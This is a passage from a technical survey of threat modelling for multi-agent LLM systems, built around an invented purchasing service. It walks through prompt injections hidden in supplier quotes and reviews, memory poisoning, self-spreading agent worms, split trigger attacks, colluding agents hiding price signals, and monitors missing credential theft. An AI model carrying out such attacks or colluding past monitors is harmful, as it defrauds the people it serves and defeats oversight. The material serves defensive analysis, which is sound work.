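A combination like this can also distort risk ratings. Anbiaee and colleagues score likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply them. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. A leaked transaction number might score 3 for likelihood and 1 for impact, which makes it a medium risk. A team that scores the leak without noticing that the number gives access to the credential service may fix it last.

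### Working back from the attacker's goal

Attack trees, which the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, reverse the procedure by starting from the attacker's goal. The analyst writes the goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each way into smaller steps. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one, while others contain steps that must all succeed.

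Here is a small tree for the purchasing service, with invented costs to the attacker:

- **Goal: the payment agent sends the attacker money that no employee authorised.** Any one of these branches is enough.
  - **Order as an employee:** steal an employee's password (€2,000).
  - **Hijack the coordinator.** Both steps are necessary.
    - Plant an instruction, either in a quote (€100) or on a review website (€300).
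    - Make the coordinator produce an order that the payment agent accepts (€200).
  - **Redirect a genuine order.** Both steps are necessary.
    - Write a false bank account for an established supplier into the shared memory (€100).
    - Wait until an employee orders from that supplier and the coordinator copies the account number (€50).

To find the cheapest attack, the analyst adds the costs of steps that must all succeed and takes the lowest cost among alternatives. Hijacking the coordinator costs €100 + €200 = €300, and redirecting an order costs €150. If the company stops suppliers from writing bank details into the memory, the cheapest attack costs €300. If it also filters the quotes, the cheapest attack costs €500, because the attacker can still use the review website. Better passwords would not raise the cost of the cheapest attack until both cheaper branches were closed.

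The tree also shows how harmless-looking steps can combine into an attack. The payment for an order can go to a thief even when every component works as designed: the memory accepts an update from a registered supplier, the coordinator reads the stored record, and the payment agent pays an order below its limit.

Aviv and colleagues give a longer chain of this type. A user asks an agent to buy one camera for at most $50. A software update has loosened the rule that a helper agent uses to check proposed mandates against the user's request. A merchant then claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming the payee. The helper agent raises no warning, the user approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. The attack needs the loosened rule, the misleading catalogue and the incomplete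 quote, so fixing any one stops it.

A tree contains only ways of reaching the goal at the top. Extending the tree above would never add the six chair quotes, because an employee did order chairs and the payment was within the limit. The company would need another tree, with "the coordinator accepts a bad quote as the best available" at the top. A list of attack goals is a reasonable guide to which trees to draw. Aviv and colleagues use six for AP2: unauthorised payment, manipulation of a mandate's content, use of a valid authorisation beyond its scope, breach of confidentiality, denial of a genuine transaction, and blocking of an authorised payment.

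Attack trees also go out of date in an open system. A newly registered supplier agent may bring a new tool, which adds a branch that did not exist when the analyst drew the tree.

### Using catalogues and published attacks

A team can save much of this work by starting with a catalogue and checking which entries apply. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software risks, maintains several catalogues for agents. Its main agentic taxonomy is *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies that taxonomy to systems of several agents. A shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, has a 2026 edition with entries numbered from ASI01, the hijacking of an agent's goal, to ASI10. OWASP also issued version 2 of *Securing Agentic Applications* in November 2026.

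MITRE ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It changes continually, so a threat model should record which release it uses. *MCPThreatHive* describes both ATLAS and STRIDE as built around concrete system actions, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that ATLAS has since added techniques specific to agents. They also point to a Microsoft taxonomy of 27 failure modes, drawn from exercises in which testers attacked Microsoft's own systems. These include "multi-agent jailbreaks", attacks on a model's safety rules that involve several agents.

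Where no suitable catalogue exists, researchers can build one from the literature. Acharya and Gupta (2026) did this for the Model Context Protocol in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*. They collected every attack described in 12 papers on the protocol and 4 general surveys of agent security. They then used open coding, a qualitative research method that derives categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They labelled the attacks by theme, merged overlapping labels and arranged the result into 23 attack types in 7 categories. Finally, they compared this list with STRIDE, an OWASP list and a dataset of about 177,000 tools.

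Their list was broader than the tests then available. None of the three benchmarks they examined covered hijacked sessions, replayed messages or confusion between MCP and another protocol such as A2A. A team that took its attack types from one of these benchmarks would have unintentionally left those attacks out.

The number of entries in a list of expected attacks means little by itself, because a longer list may cover more attacks or may divide the same attacks more finely. For MCP, Acharya and Gupta cite studies that count 16, 17 and 20 threats or attack types. They count 23 themselves, and Shen and colleagues count 38. Shen and colleagues built their list by breaking the protocol into parts, comparing it with existing frameworks, adding real incidents and sorting the results by where a fix would go.

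Entries can also overlap. Acharya and Gupta list malicious instructions in a tool's description and malicious instructions in a tool's output as separate attack types. A third type, "prompt injection via tool", is malicious content in either. A filter that stopped the first two would seem to stop three attack types, although the first two already cover almost all of the third.

Catalogues of attacks are weakest where nobody has published. Criminals rarely publish their methods, and researchers prefer attacks they can demonstrate in a laboratory within a few weeks. For example, nearly all the evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined kept the set of agents fixed, so a catalogue based on that work will contain few attacks that depend on agents joining and leaving.

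### Asking a language model for candidates

Generating threats with a language model reduces this dependence on published attacks. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) started from an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. For each component, boundary and pattern of operation, they prompted a model to reason like an attacker and to explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats in twelve areas.

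One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI carried out the first review, checking whether each threat was technically sound, relevant to multi-agent systems and sufficiently different from older risks. The team revised or removed the threats that failed. The paper's abstract mentions validation by domain experts, but its account of the method describes this first round as the work of one person. Without a second set of judgements for comparison, nobody can tell how much the result reflects that reviewer's opinions.

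The final list has 193 items in nine categories. Data leakage, non-determinism and exploitation of trust have 34 items each. The coupling of agents and tools has 21, identity and provenance 19, memory poisoning and workflow architecture 16 each, timing and monitoring 12, and injection 7. Nguyen and colleagues then scored sixteen security frameworks against the list.

The 193 items are better understood as headings, although the team calls them distinct. After the expert review, the team still planned a separate literature search for each of about 1,700 threats, so most of the reduction to 193 seems to come from grouping threats rather than rejecting bad candidates. One heading, on gaps in what users can see, contains six separate threats. Another, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", cannot be a distinct attack type because it has no definite content.

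Some threats appear twice. One entry covers the risk that suggestions in a user's document may run tools without showing which tools ran or what data they used. Another entry, under a different heading, describes the same problem in nearly the same words. Two more entries describe an attacker hiding in one of several identical copies of an agent. Other threats involve no attacker. In one, customer-service agents trained on feedback from different regions treat the same customer in confusingly different ways. No defence against attackers will detect this problem, though it may be worth fixing.

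The instruction to explain what was new may have made this worse, because a model can nearly always produce an explanation. For example, one listed attack puts false records in DNS, the Internet's address book, which can send messages to the wrong computer. The attack is described as different because it would affect many agents at once, but it would also affect many ordinary programs at once.

The method produces ideas that a tired analyst might miss. One entry describes an attacker who submits a dangerous request on a Friday, knowing that the system will approve it automatically if no human responds within two hours. Any company with automatic approvals could check for that in minutes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their items are plausible attacks, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The list works well as raw material for human analysts. It is less suitable as a denominator for percentages,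 because it counts repeated threats twice and counts a heading with six threats as one.

Researchers can test whether categories are distinct. In *EvoRiskBench* (2026), 20 volunteers with relevant experience sorted 11 attack scenarios without seeing the intended answers. The most common answer was the intended one in all 11 cases. Agreement between participants was 0.904 for where a risk enters the system and 0.723 for its effect, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scenarios were representative examples, so borderline cases would probably have caused more disagreement. Even so, a similar exercise with a sample of the 193 items would quickly show which ones people cannot tell apart.

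### Anticipating attacks that nobody has seen

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe threats that the structure of a multi-agent system permits but that have not yet been widely observed, so that designers can respond while protocols are still changing. They see this as complementing MAESTRO, which concentrates on known threats to deployed systems.

The analyst begins with the system's features. For example, agents may have private information, communicate in ordinary language, share stored data and influence one another through a network. The analyst then asks what a capable attacker could do with each feature. In the purchasing service, suppliers can write free text in their quotes and would all benefit from higher prices. These features suggest the last threat in the table, in which rival suppliers hide signals in their wording and take turns winning. The company can add this threat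 to the list even if it has never caught anyone doing it.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues identify ten classes of threat, including secret collusion, attacks by swarms of agents, attacks on the agents that supervise others, and failures that cascade through a network. The classes overlap, so an incident in which a swarm attacks a supervisor and causes a cascade would belong to three of them. The group says it preferred simplicity to strict formalism. For a coverage check, though, "swarm attacks" is too broad to be one row, because a defence might stop a flood of messages but fail to stop many agents from each collecting a small part of a secret.

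It is also hard to know when to stop adding threats to the list. Almost anything can go wrong when agents can say anything to each other, and if nobody has seen an attack, there is no record of how often it happens or how much damage it does. The company can keep the list manageable by recording which feature of the system makes each threat possible, then asking whether it needs that feature. If quotes contained only a price, a quantity and a delivery date, suppliers would have much less room for hidden signals, although they could still use the last digits of the price.

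## Which attacks depend on agents interacting?

Rival suppliers can fix prices by taking turns winning orders, but this requires several suppliers. A hidden instruction in a quote could fool a purchasing agent that worked alone. The company can deal with the hidden instruction by improving the agent that reads quotes, but it can find the price-fixing only by comparing suppliers.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. A successful attack on a multi-agent system doesn't support this claim if it would have worked just as well on one agent. Yang and colleagues took this into account when they sorted the 197 works in their review. They count a result as specific to multi-agent systems only if interaction changes the outcome or the property under attack depends on interaction.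 Of the 197 works, 115 had passed peer review or had at least ten citations, and 82 were less established.

### The path from attacker to failure

Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a path with three parts: the attacker's starting position, the interfaces that the attacker's influence crosses, and the failure that results. An interface is a point where information, stored data, decisions, authority or security controls pass from one part of the system to another. They identify six:

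- **Admission:** the system lets in a user, an agent, a message or outside data. The registry accepts a new supplier.
- **Message transfer:** one agent sends something to another. A supplier agent sends a quote to the coordinator.
- **State propagation:** an agent stores information that affects another agent or a later task. A delivery record influences next month's order.
- **Authority transfer and action:** an agent uses a power or hands it on. The coordinator tells the payment agent to pay.
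- **Collective commitment:** separate outputs become one decision. Several firms vote to suspend a supplier.
- **Detection and intervention:** a monitor observes the system and blocks, isolates or repairs something. It can act only on what it can see.

A path ends in one or more of seven failures.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example in the purchasing service |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The attacker's influence escapes from the agent or task where it entered | A false account number spreads from one note to three orders |
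| Independence | Agents that should provide separate evidence depend on one another | One firm owns all six bidders |
| Group decision | An attacker changes a vote or other joint result | Malicious members get an honest supplier suspended |
| Goal | Interaction moves an agent away from its authorised objective | Suppliers persuade the coordinator to stop caring about price |
| Confidentiality | Protected information reaches the wrong agent | A supplier works out the budget from several harmless answers |
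| Authorisation | An instruction or permission has effects beyond its original purpose | A supplier's remark leads to a payment |
| Availability | One agent degrades the service for others | Thousands of revised quotes keep the coordinator busy |

Attacks with the same name can cause different failures. A false delivery record, for example, might spread to other orders, expose a price or do nothing. A change in behaviour is a security failure only if it violates a stated property. If suppliers' arguments make the coordinator slightly worse at comparing chairs, the company has a quality problem, but not necessarily a security problem.

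### Eight recurring paths

Yang and colleagues found eight paths that recur across the literature. The table gives each path a plain name and counts the works that Yang and colleagues list as representative evidence for it. A work counts as "established" if it had passed peer review or reached ten citations. Some works appear in several rows.

| Path | Typical mechanism | Established works | Newer works |
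|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful combination | Inputs that each look acceptable do harm once a later step joins them | 10 | 5 |
| Spread and persistence | An agent passes on a malicious instruction or leaves it in stored data | 11 | 8 |
| Rerouting | An attacker rewrites messages or changes which agent receives them | 7 | 7 |
| Coordinated manipulation | Members pretend to be independent and push a joint decision | 13 | 10 |
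| Peer steering | Other agents gradually shift an agent's goal | 4, on related questions | 3 |
| Leakage between agents | Several permitted views reveal a secret when someone puts them together | 11 | 4 |
| Borrowed authority | A trusted agent relays an attacker's text to a more powerful one | 10 | 9 |
| Resource interference | One agent blocks others or overloads something they share | 1 | 2 |

There is little direct evidence for peer steering or resource interference. To demonstrate peer steering, a study has to state the goal an agent was supposed to keep, then show that other agents moved it past a limit that nobody authorised them to cross. Most of the related work shows something weaker, such as one agent persuading another to change an answer. CORBA, in which blocking spreads from agent to agent, is the only direct study of resource interference among the established works. Researchers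 have rarely tested either path, so the company can't conclude from the limited evidence that either is unlikely.

A high count doesn't mean that an attack is common in practice either. Researchers may study coordinated manipulation so often because debate games are easy to set up. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks and released code or data. Most of that evidence came from single agents. They caution that this pattern may not hold beyond the studies they selected.

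### What does interaction contribute?

Suppose a hidden instruction in a quote makes the purchasing service pay for unwanted goods in 30 of 100 trials. To find out what interaction contributes, testers can give the same quote to a single agent that does the whole job with the same model, tools and information. If that agent also makes about 30 wrongful payments in 100 trials, the system has inherited a single agent's weakness. If it makes 10, interaction has amplified the weakness. Interaction can also amplify an attack by making it reach further or last longer, or by giving it access to more powerful tools.

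Some failures appear only when pieces are combined, so testers have to try each piece alone as well as all of them together. For example, if two harmless-looking phrases each cause no wrongful payments alone but cause 60 together, the combination is responsible.

Collusion requires at least two agents, so it has no single-agent version to compare with. Testers instead keep all the agents and change only how they interact. For example, they could let rival suppliers exchange messages in half of the trials and check whether prices are higher in those trials.

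The result affects what the company should fix. Improving one agent can fix an inherited weakness. An amplified weakness may also require fewer connections between agents or narrower permissions, while a harmful combination requires a check on the assembled plan.

These comparisons are difficult because replacing three agents with one removes their messages, their separate permissions and their shared memory all at once, so a difference in the results could come from any of these changes. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting any others that changed with it. They also point out that interaction sometimes makes a system safer. For example, a separate payment agent may refuse an order that a lone agent would have paid. Many published evaluations leave out the comparison needed to support their claims.

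### An instruction that spreads between agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious instruction could spread by itself on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active instances. The tests used unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network. An agent counted as infected only if the instruction survived a restart, ran automatically and then went out to other agents.

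The experiment tested five language models, three ways of delivering the instruction and three harmful tasks in 2,250 trials. The attack succeeded in 63% of them. The success rate was highest, at 82%, when the instruction arrived in an add-on from the platform's community marketplace. In further tests, the instruction passed through up to five agents in a row. Transmission weakened mainly because models reworded the instruction as they passed it on in text. The platform's sandbox, which restricts what an agent can touch, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public deployments that Zhang and colleagues examined had turned on the controls that would interrupt the attack.

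The first infection requires only one careless agent, so it does not depend on interaction. Interaction amplifies the attack by letting it spread to other agents. If every channel between agents were closed, the infected agent could still harm its owner, but it could not infect others.

How far an instruction travels also depends on which agents pass it on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 agents, three of which received malicious content at the start. On average, each agent infected early on passed the content to 1.3 to 2.1 others. But 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the agent whose output was read by the most others in its run. In the purchasing service, that would probably be the coordinator, so an infected coordinator is likely to spread an instruction further than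 an infected supplier.

Mistakes can spread in the same way without an attacker. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in groups of agents. By the end, an average of 82% to 100% of the agents had come to rely on it, depending on who could read whose output.

Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for early growth. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent relying on the claim passes that reliance to a given reader in one round, and $\delta$ the rate at which agents drop the claim per round. Let $A$ be a table showing who reads whom, and $\rho(A)$ its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back into one another. The claim gains ground at first if

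$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

When all $n$ agents read each other, $\rho(A) = n-1$. For decentralised groups, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. With five agents that all read each other, $\beta\rho(A)$ would be $0.37 \times 4 = 1.48$, about 59 times $\delta$. The agents would have to correct themselves far more often to stop the claim from growing.

The condition is only a rough guide. It assumes that each attempt to pass on the claim succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful when all the agents use the same model. Also, $\rho(A) = 0$ for a one-way chain because nothing feeds back, but a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last.

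### Harmless parts that combine into harm

An attack that spreads between agents needs one malicious instruction that stays recognisable as it moves. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) instead splits an attack into two parts that are meant to look harmless, a trigger phrase in a user's request and extra text in the hidden instructions of one compromised remote agent. A client agent divides the request into pieces and sends them to different agents, and the attack activates when the piece with the trigger reaches the compromised agent.

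The chance of success is therefore roughly the chance that the trigger reaches that agent, multiplied by the chance that the hidden text then works. If these are 80% and 75%, the attack succeeds 60% of the time.

The experiment includes the comparisons needed to test whether the attack depends on combining its two parts. Arif and colleagues tested each setup with neither part, only the trigger, only the hidden text, and both. They used three small open models and three network layouts, with 50 runs per configuration. With both parts present, the average success rate for each model was 23–33% before they optimised the attack and 60–65% afterwards.

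In one optimised configuration, the hidden text alone activated the attack in about half the runs, compared with all of them when the trigger was also present. Roughly half of the attack's success in that configuration therefore did not depend on combining the two, although Arif and colleagues describe false activations as near zero in their summary. The attacker in the experiment could adjust how strongly the trigger drew a request towards the compromised agent, and a real attacker may have less control. The experiment counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the output, so it measured activation and not damage.

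*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026) reports a similar effect within a single plan. An authorised employee submits one request, and a coordinating agent divides it into subtasks. In 10 of 14 business scenarios (71%), the resulting plan violated a policy although every subtask passed six kinds of automated check. Checks on the whole plan caught all ten confirmed attacks without a false alarm, which suggests that the problem was in the combination of subtasks. The sample is small, so the 71% is a rough figure.

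The purchasing service could fail in the same way. An employee might ask the coordinator to "prepare the supplier meeting" by collecting last year's prices, summarising this year's budget and sending the participants a briefing. Each subtask is routine, but every supplier would learn from the briefing how much the company can spend.

### True reports that mislead a group

In *Lying with Truths* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be wrong even when every report it receives is true. They used Twitter posts about six news events that had produced rumours, keeping only posts that earlier researchers had labelled as true or as non-rumours. One attacking agent drafted a misleading story from these posts, another chose and ordered the fragments, and a third tested whether the sequence was convincing. Several false accounts then published the fragments as if they were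 independent.

A rival could do this to a supplier in the purchasing example. One account reports that the supplier changed its delivery firm in March, another reports that three orders arrived late that month, and a third quotes the supplier's apology. All three statements are true, but the orders may have been late because of a strike. An agent looking for an explanation might conclude that the supplier had hired an incompetent delivery firm.

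Hu and colleagues tested 14 models in the role of a neutral analyst, with five analysts for each false conclusion. Analysts using proprietary models accepted the false conclusion in 74.4% of cases, and those using open-weight models accepted it in 70.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% to 91.5%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest model tested, had the lowest rate, so the averages may overstate how readily current models accept false conclusions. The analysts' conclusions then went to a majority vote or an AI judge, which accepted the false conclusion more than 60% of the time.

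When Hu and colleagues replaced the team of attacking agents with a single agent on one of the six events, the attack's success rate fell from 77.0% to 26.8%. This shows that dividing the work among several attacking agents produced a more convincing set of posts, but not that the victims were easier to fool because there were several of them.

The later vote is more relevant to that question. Five analysts who read the same selected posts seem to give five independent opinions, but a single attacker has influenced them all. A test of this effect would keep the analysts and the vote but give each analyst posts from a different source. If the vote then rejected the false conclusion more often, the shared source would explain part of the failure.

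### From a supplier's remark to a payment

An attack in practice can follow several of the eight paths. Yang and colleagues give an example in which outside content passes through trusted agents until it reaches one that can run code or send email. Each handover looks valid to the agents involved. A version of this in the purchasing service might go as follows:

1. **Admission.** A registered supplier is allowed to report on its deliveries. After delivering some desks, it adds a sentence to its report: "Facilities has approved our €1,200 assembly service for future orders." Nobody has approved it.
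2. **Message transfer.** The supplier agent sends the report to the coordinator. The message has a valid signature and contains no obvious command.
3. **State propagation.** The coordinator summarises the report in the shared memory as "Assembly service approved by facilities". The summary leaves out that the supplier was the only source.
4. **Authority transfer.** Six weeks later, an employee orders forty chairs. The supplier quotes €3,600, and the coordinator adds the assembly service because its own notes say it has approval. It sends the payment agent an order for €4,800.
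5. **Action.** The payment agent sees a genuine request from an employee, an order from the usual coordinator and a total below €5,000. It pays.

The company has lost €1,200 on a service that no employee requested, so the spending property has failed. The remark stayed in stored data and later carried the coordinator's authority. A monitor that checked each message separately would probably have found nothing wrong, because detecting the problem required connecting the payment with a supplier's report from six weeks earlier.

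It is not yet clear whether interaction caused the failure. To find out, testers could give the same report and the same later request to one agent that keeps its own notes and makes its own payments. If it bought the assembly service just as often, the weakness would be inherited from the individual agent, which accepts unverified claims of approval. If it did so less often, the next test could keep all the agents and make the coordinator record the source of every note. A sharp fall in wrongful payments would suggest that the problem was the summary in step 3, where the supplier's claim began to look like the company's own decision.

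### Older attacks on reputation systems

Many of these attacks resemble ones that researchers had catalogued before language-model agents existed. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, studied systems that collect feedback about participants, turn it into scores and make the scores available to others. They assume that every attacker is an insider, because anyone can join, and that one attacker may hold several identities. They divide the attacks into five classes:

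- **Self-promotion:** attackers raise their own scores.
- **Whitewashing:** attackers escape a bad record, often by returning under a new name.
- **Slander:** attackers submit false complaints about others.
- **Orchestrated attacks:** a group combines several of these methods.
- **Denial of service:** attackers stop the system from calculating or distributing scores.

Requiring proof of a real transaction doesn't prevent self-promotion. Two suppliers can repeatedly buy cheap items from each other and leave a positive rating after each purchase. Each rating comes from a real purchase, but the ratings aren't independent because the suppliers are working together. Researchers observed this pattern in Maze, a file-sharing network.

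If a few complaints sharply reduce a supplier's score, a small group can ruin an honest supplier through slander, but if the score falls slowly, a dishonest supplier can keep cheating for longer. A system that ignores complaints is immune to slander, but its honest users can't warn one another.

The methods can also reinforce each other. Many reputation systems give more weight to raters who have good reputations themselves. A supplier that cheats a customer can therefore have its partners slander that customer, so that the customer's complaint counts for less. The supplier can then cheat for longer before it needs a new name.

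Self-promotion by a group and slander fit Yang and colleagues' path of coordinated manipulation. Denial of service fits their path of resource interference, so the older literature may suggest tests for that path, for which there is little direct evidence in systems of language-model agents. Whitewashing doesn't fit any of the eight paths neatly, because none of them focuses on an attacker who leaves and comes back. The purchasing company should give it a separate row in its list of attack types.

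Language models also make false complaints, an old attack, more dangerous. In a system that accepts only numerical ratings, a false complaint can do little more than lower a supplier's score. If the coordinator is a language model that reads written reviews, the complaint can also contain an instruction to order from someone else.

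## What does it mean for defences to cover an attack type?

Once the purchasing company has a list of attack types, it can check which ones its defences address. The usual tool is a coverage matrix, a table with one row for each attack type and one column for each defence. An analyst marks a cell if the defence should work against that type of attack. The marks are judgements about what a defence is meant to do, so finding out how often it succeeds takes an experiment.

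### Counting the marks

To stop an attack that is under way, the company has to notice it and then cut off whatever carries it. A row therefore counts as covered only if at least one defence detects the attack and at least one isolates its source. (A defence that makes the attack impossible, such as a spending limit that the bank enforces, counts as both.) For $n$ attack types, let $d_i = 1$ if some defence detects type $i$ and $s_i = 1$ if some defence isolates it, with 0 otherwise. The claimed coverage is

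$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i s_i.$$

The table below applies this to the eight threats to the purchasing service. It puts all the detecting defences in one column and all the isolating ones in another. The defences and the losses in the last column are invented. Each loss estimates what the threat would cost per year if the company did nothing.

| Attack type | Detection | Isolation | Yearly loss |
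|---|---|---|---|
| A firm registers under a name close to a well-known supplier's | Yes: the registry compares names | Yes: the registry suspends the agent | €3,000 |
| A supplier writes a false delivery record about a rival | Yes: a monitor compares the writer with the firm named | Yes: the memory stops accepting its records | €2,000 |
| A supplier denies having agreed to a price | Yes: its signed quote disproves the denial | No: the company still needs the chairs | €1,000 |
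| A supplier reads a rival's quote | Yes: the access log shows it | No: the supplier already knows the price | €2,000 |
| A supplier sends thousands of revised quotes | Yes: the coordinator counts messages | Yes: the coordinator blocks the sender | €1,000 |
| A review website hides an instruction to order goods | Yes: a filter reads the page first | Yes: the coordinator discards the page | €4,000 |
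| One firm sends six quotes through six agents | No | Yes: the registry can suspend all six | €5,000 |
| Rival suppliers take turns to win | No | No: suspending them all would leave nobody to quote | €12,000 |

The company has detection for six of the eight attack types, isolation for five and both for four, so its joint coverage is 50%. If it reported only that it detects 75% of attack types and isolates 63%, readers couldn't work out the joint figure, because anywhere from three to five types could have both.

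The two defences in a row also have to work together. If the coordinator can tell that too many quotes are arriving but not which supplier is sending them, it doesn't know whom to block, and the attack would still work even though the row has two marks.

An unweighted count treats a flood of messages as equal to years of price-fixing. To weight each type by its harm $w_i$, use

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

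The four covered types account for €10,000 of the €30,000 in yearly losses, so weighted coverage is 33%. This figure depends heavily on the guess about price-fixing. If the loss from price-fixing were €2,000 instead of €12,000, weighted coverage would be 50%. The company has the least information about this loss because it can't detect price-fixing.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In the largest published tally for multi-agent systems, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats that they had drawn up with a language model. The frameworks are documents, such as standards, catalogues and toolkits. A framework scores 1 on a threat if it gives minimal guidance, 2 if the guidance is moderate or indirect, and 3 if it describes a direct and specific remedy. Nguyen and colleagues count a threat as covered if the score is at least 2.

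OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications ranked first. It covers 126 of the 193 threats (65.3%) but scores a 3 on only 28 of the 193 (14.5%). The table compares the four leading frameworks, and its middle column gives half credit for a score of 2 and full credit for a 3.

| Framework | Moderate guidance or better | With half credit | Direct and specific remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 65.3% | 39.9% | 14.5% |
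| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 33.4% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model for AI agents | 62.2% | 32.6% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 31.3% | 9.8% |

MITRE ATLAS ranks fourth by the broad measure and second by the strict one. A company choosing a framework should probably care more about the strict measure, because engineers can implement a specific remedy directly but must first interpret indirect guidance.

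General advice scores well on the broad measure. The OWASP document has ten entries, so each would have to address about thirteen of the 193 threats on average. That is possible because an instruction such as "give each tool only the permissions it needs" has some bearing on many attacks. But it doesn't explain how the purchasing company can stop a supplier from reading a rival's quote. Even a score of 3 means only that the document describes a remedy, which the company still has to install.

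The paper's abstract states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category of threat. This can't be right under the paper's own definition. OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list, which would be impossible if it covered half or less of every category. It also averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance, which is possible only if at least 11 of them score 2 or 3. The statement may be a garbled version of the paper's finding that no category averages 1.6 or more across all 16 frameworks.

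The top scorer's result also depends on whose list of threats it is checked against. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) compared OWASP's multi-agent guide with the paper's own proposed threat classes and found several that the guide did not cover. One is context confusion, where an agent has to work with text from several agents with different roles. The paper rated the guide's coverage of false inferences by a model as only partial, because the guide described them as isolated events and did not cover how they spread between agents.

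### Marks in every category

Acharya and Gupta produced a similar tally for the Model Context Protocol. They compared 12 defences with their list of 23 attack types in seven categories and found that none covered more than 34%. The defence that covered 34%, MCPSecBench, is a benchmark that tests whether attacks work. In its own results, current protections had an average success rate below 30%. Several of the other 11 are also guidance or test suites, so the tally mixes things that block attacks with things that describe or measure them.

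Three defences score 30%, which matches seven attack types out of 23. One of them, MCP-Guard, scans messages for malicious instructions. It has marks in only two categories, poisoned tools and manipulated context, which together contain seven attack types. Another, a set of "zero trust" principles (verify every request and grant as few permissions as possible), has marks in all seven categories. It would reach 30% if it dealt with one attack type in each.

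A defence can therefore have a mark in every category and still leave most attacks uncovered. The two profiles would also suit different companies. A company mainly worried about hidden instructions would get much more from MCP-Guard, although the zero-trust row looks more impressive in a table of categories.

Marking defences by category can also inflate their scores. MCPS, a system for signing messages, has marks in two categories that contain six attack types, and its score of 26% matches six out of 23. But Acharya and Gupta write elsewhere that nothing yet addresses two of those six, session hijacking and confusion between protocols. Without those two, MCPS would cover four types, or 17%.

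Acharya and Gupta also propose their own design, MCPShield, which combines four layers of defence. They say it covers 21 of the 23 attack types, or 91%. They call this figure theoretical because nobody has built the system, so it is best read as a plan for what to build. The 21 include confusion between protocols, although they call their treatment of it preliminary. One of the two types left out is memory poisoning, which in the purchasing service includes false delivery records.

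### An attack type and its variants

The same problem arises within an attack type, because it can have many variants. Suppose the company renames the row about the review website to "hidden instruction in outside text". Outside text also arrives in quotes and delivery updates, but the company's filter checks only web pages. Joint coverage stays at 4/8 if the analyst keeps one row and marks it as covered, but falls to 4/10, or 40%, if each source gets its own row, even though the defences are the same.

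In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish full from partial coverage. They recorded 4,047 sessions in which an agent worked normally or came under attack, and they report that the attacks represent 14 of 25 OWASP threat categories, three of them only partly. They also compare earlier benchmarks with their own 12 kinds of attack. A benchmark gets only a partial mark if it names a category such as "prompt injection" without separating its variants, such as an instruction in a tool's description and an instruction in the tool's response.

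Their results show how much the difference can matter. They gave monitors two kinds of evidence. Application evidence is the user's request, the tool descriptions and the agent's messages. Kernel evidence is a log of the operations that the agent's programs request from the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting another computer. A monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a random attack session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

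A tool can steal passwords and keys by reading them directly or by quietly copying them into a log. Monitors with only application evidence scored 0.88 on average for direct reading but 0.59 for copying into a log, because the copying never appeared in the agent's messages. Monitors with only kernel evidence averaged 0.88 for direct reading and 0.98 for copying. A company that tested an application monitor on direct theft could truthfully mark "credential theft" as covered and still miss most thefts through logs.

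A category can also rest on very little data. The sessions include 264 successful attacks that made the agent run a harmful command, but only 11 that tampered with its audit log. Both count equally towards the 14 categories. All the sessions involve a single agent, so even complete coverage of the 25 categories would leave out the six chair quotes.

### What ordinary security learned from ATT&CK

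Companies have used coverage to sell security products for years. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions, such as stealing stored passwords. Security products monitor a company's computers using detection rules, and vendors label each rule with the techniques it should detect. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the rules of three commercial products as they stood in October 2022 and found that each product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques.

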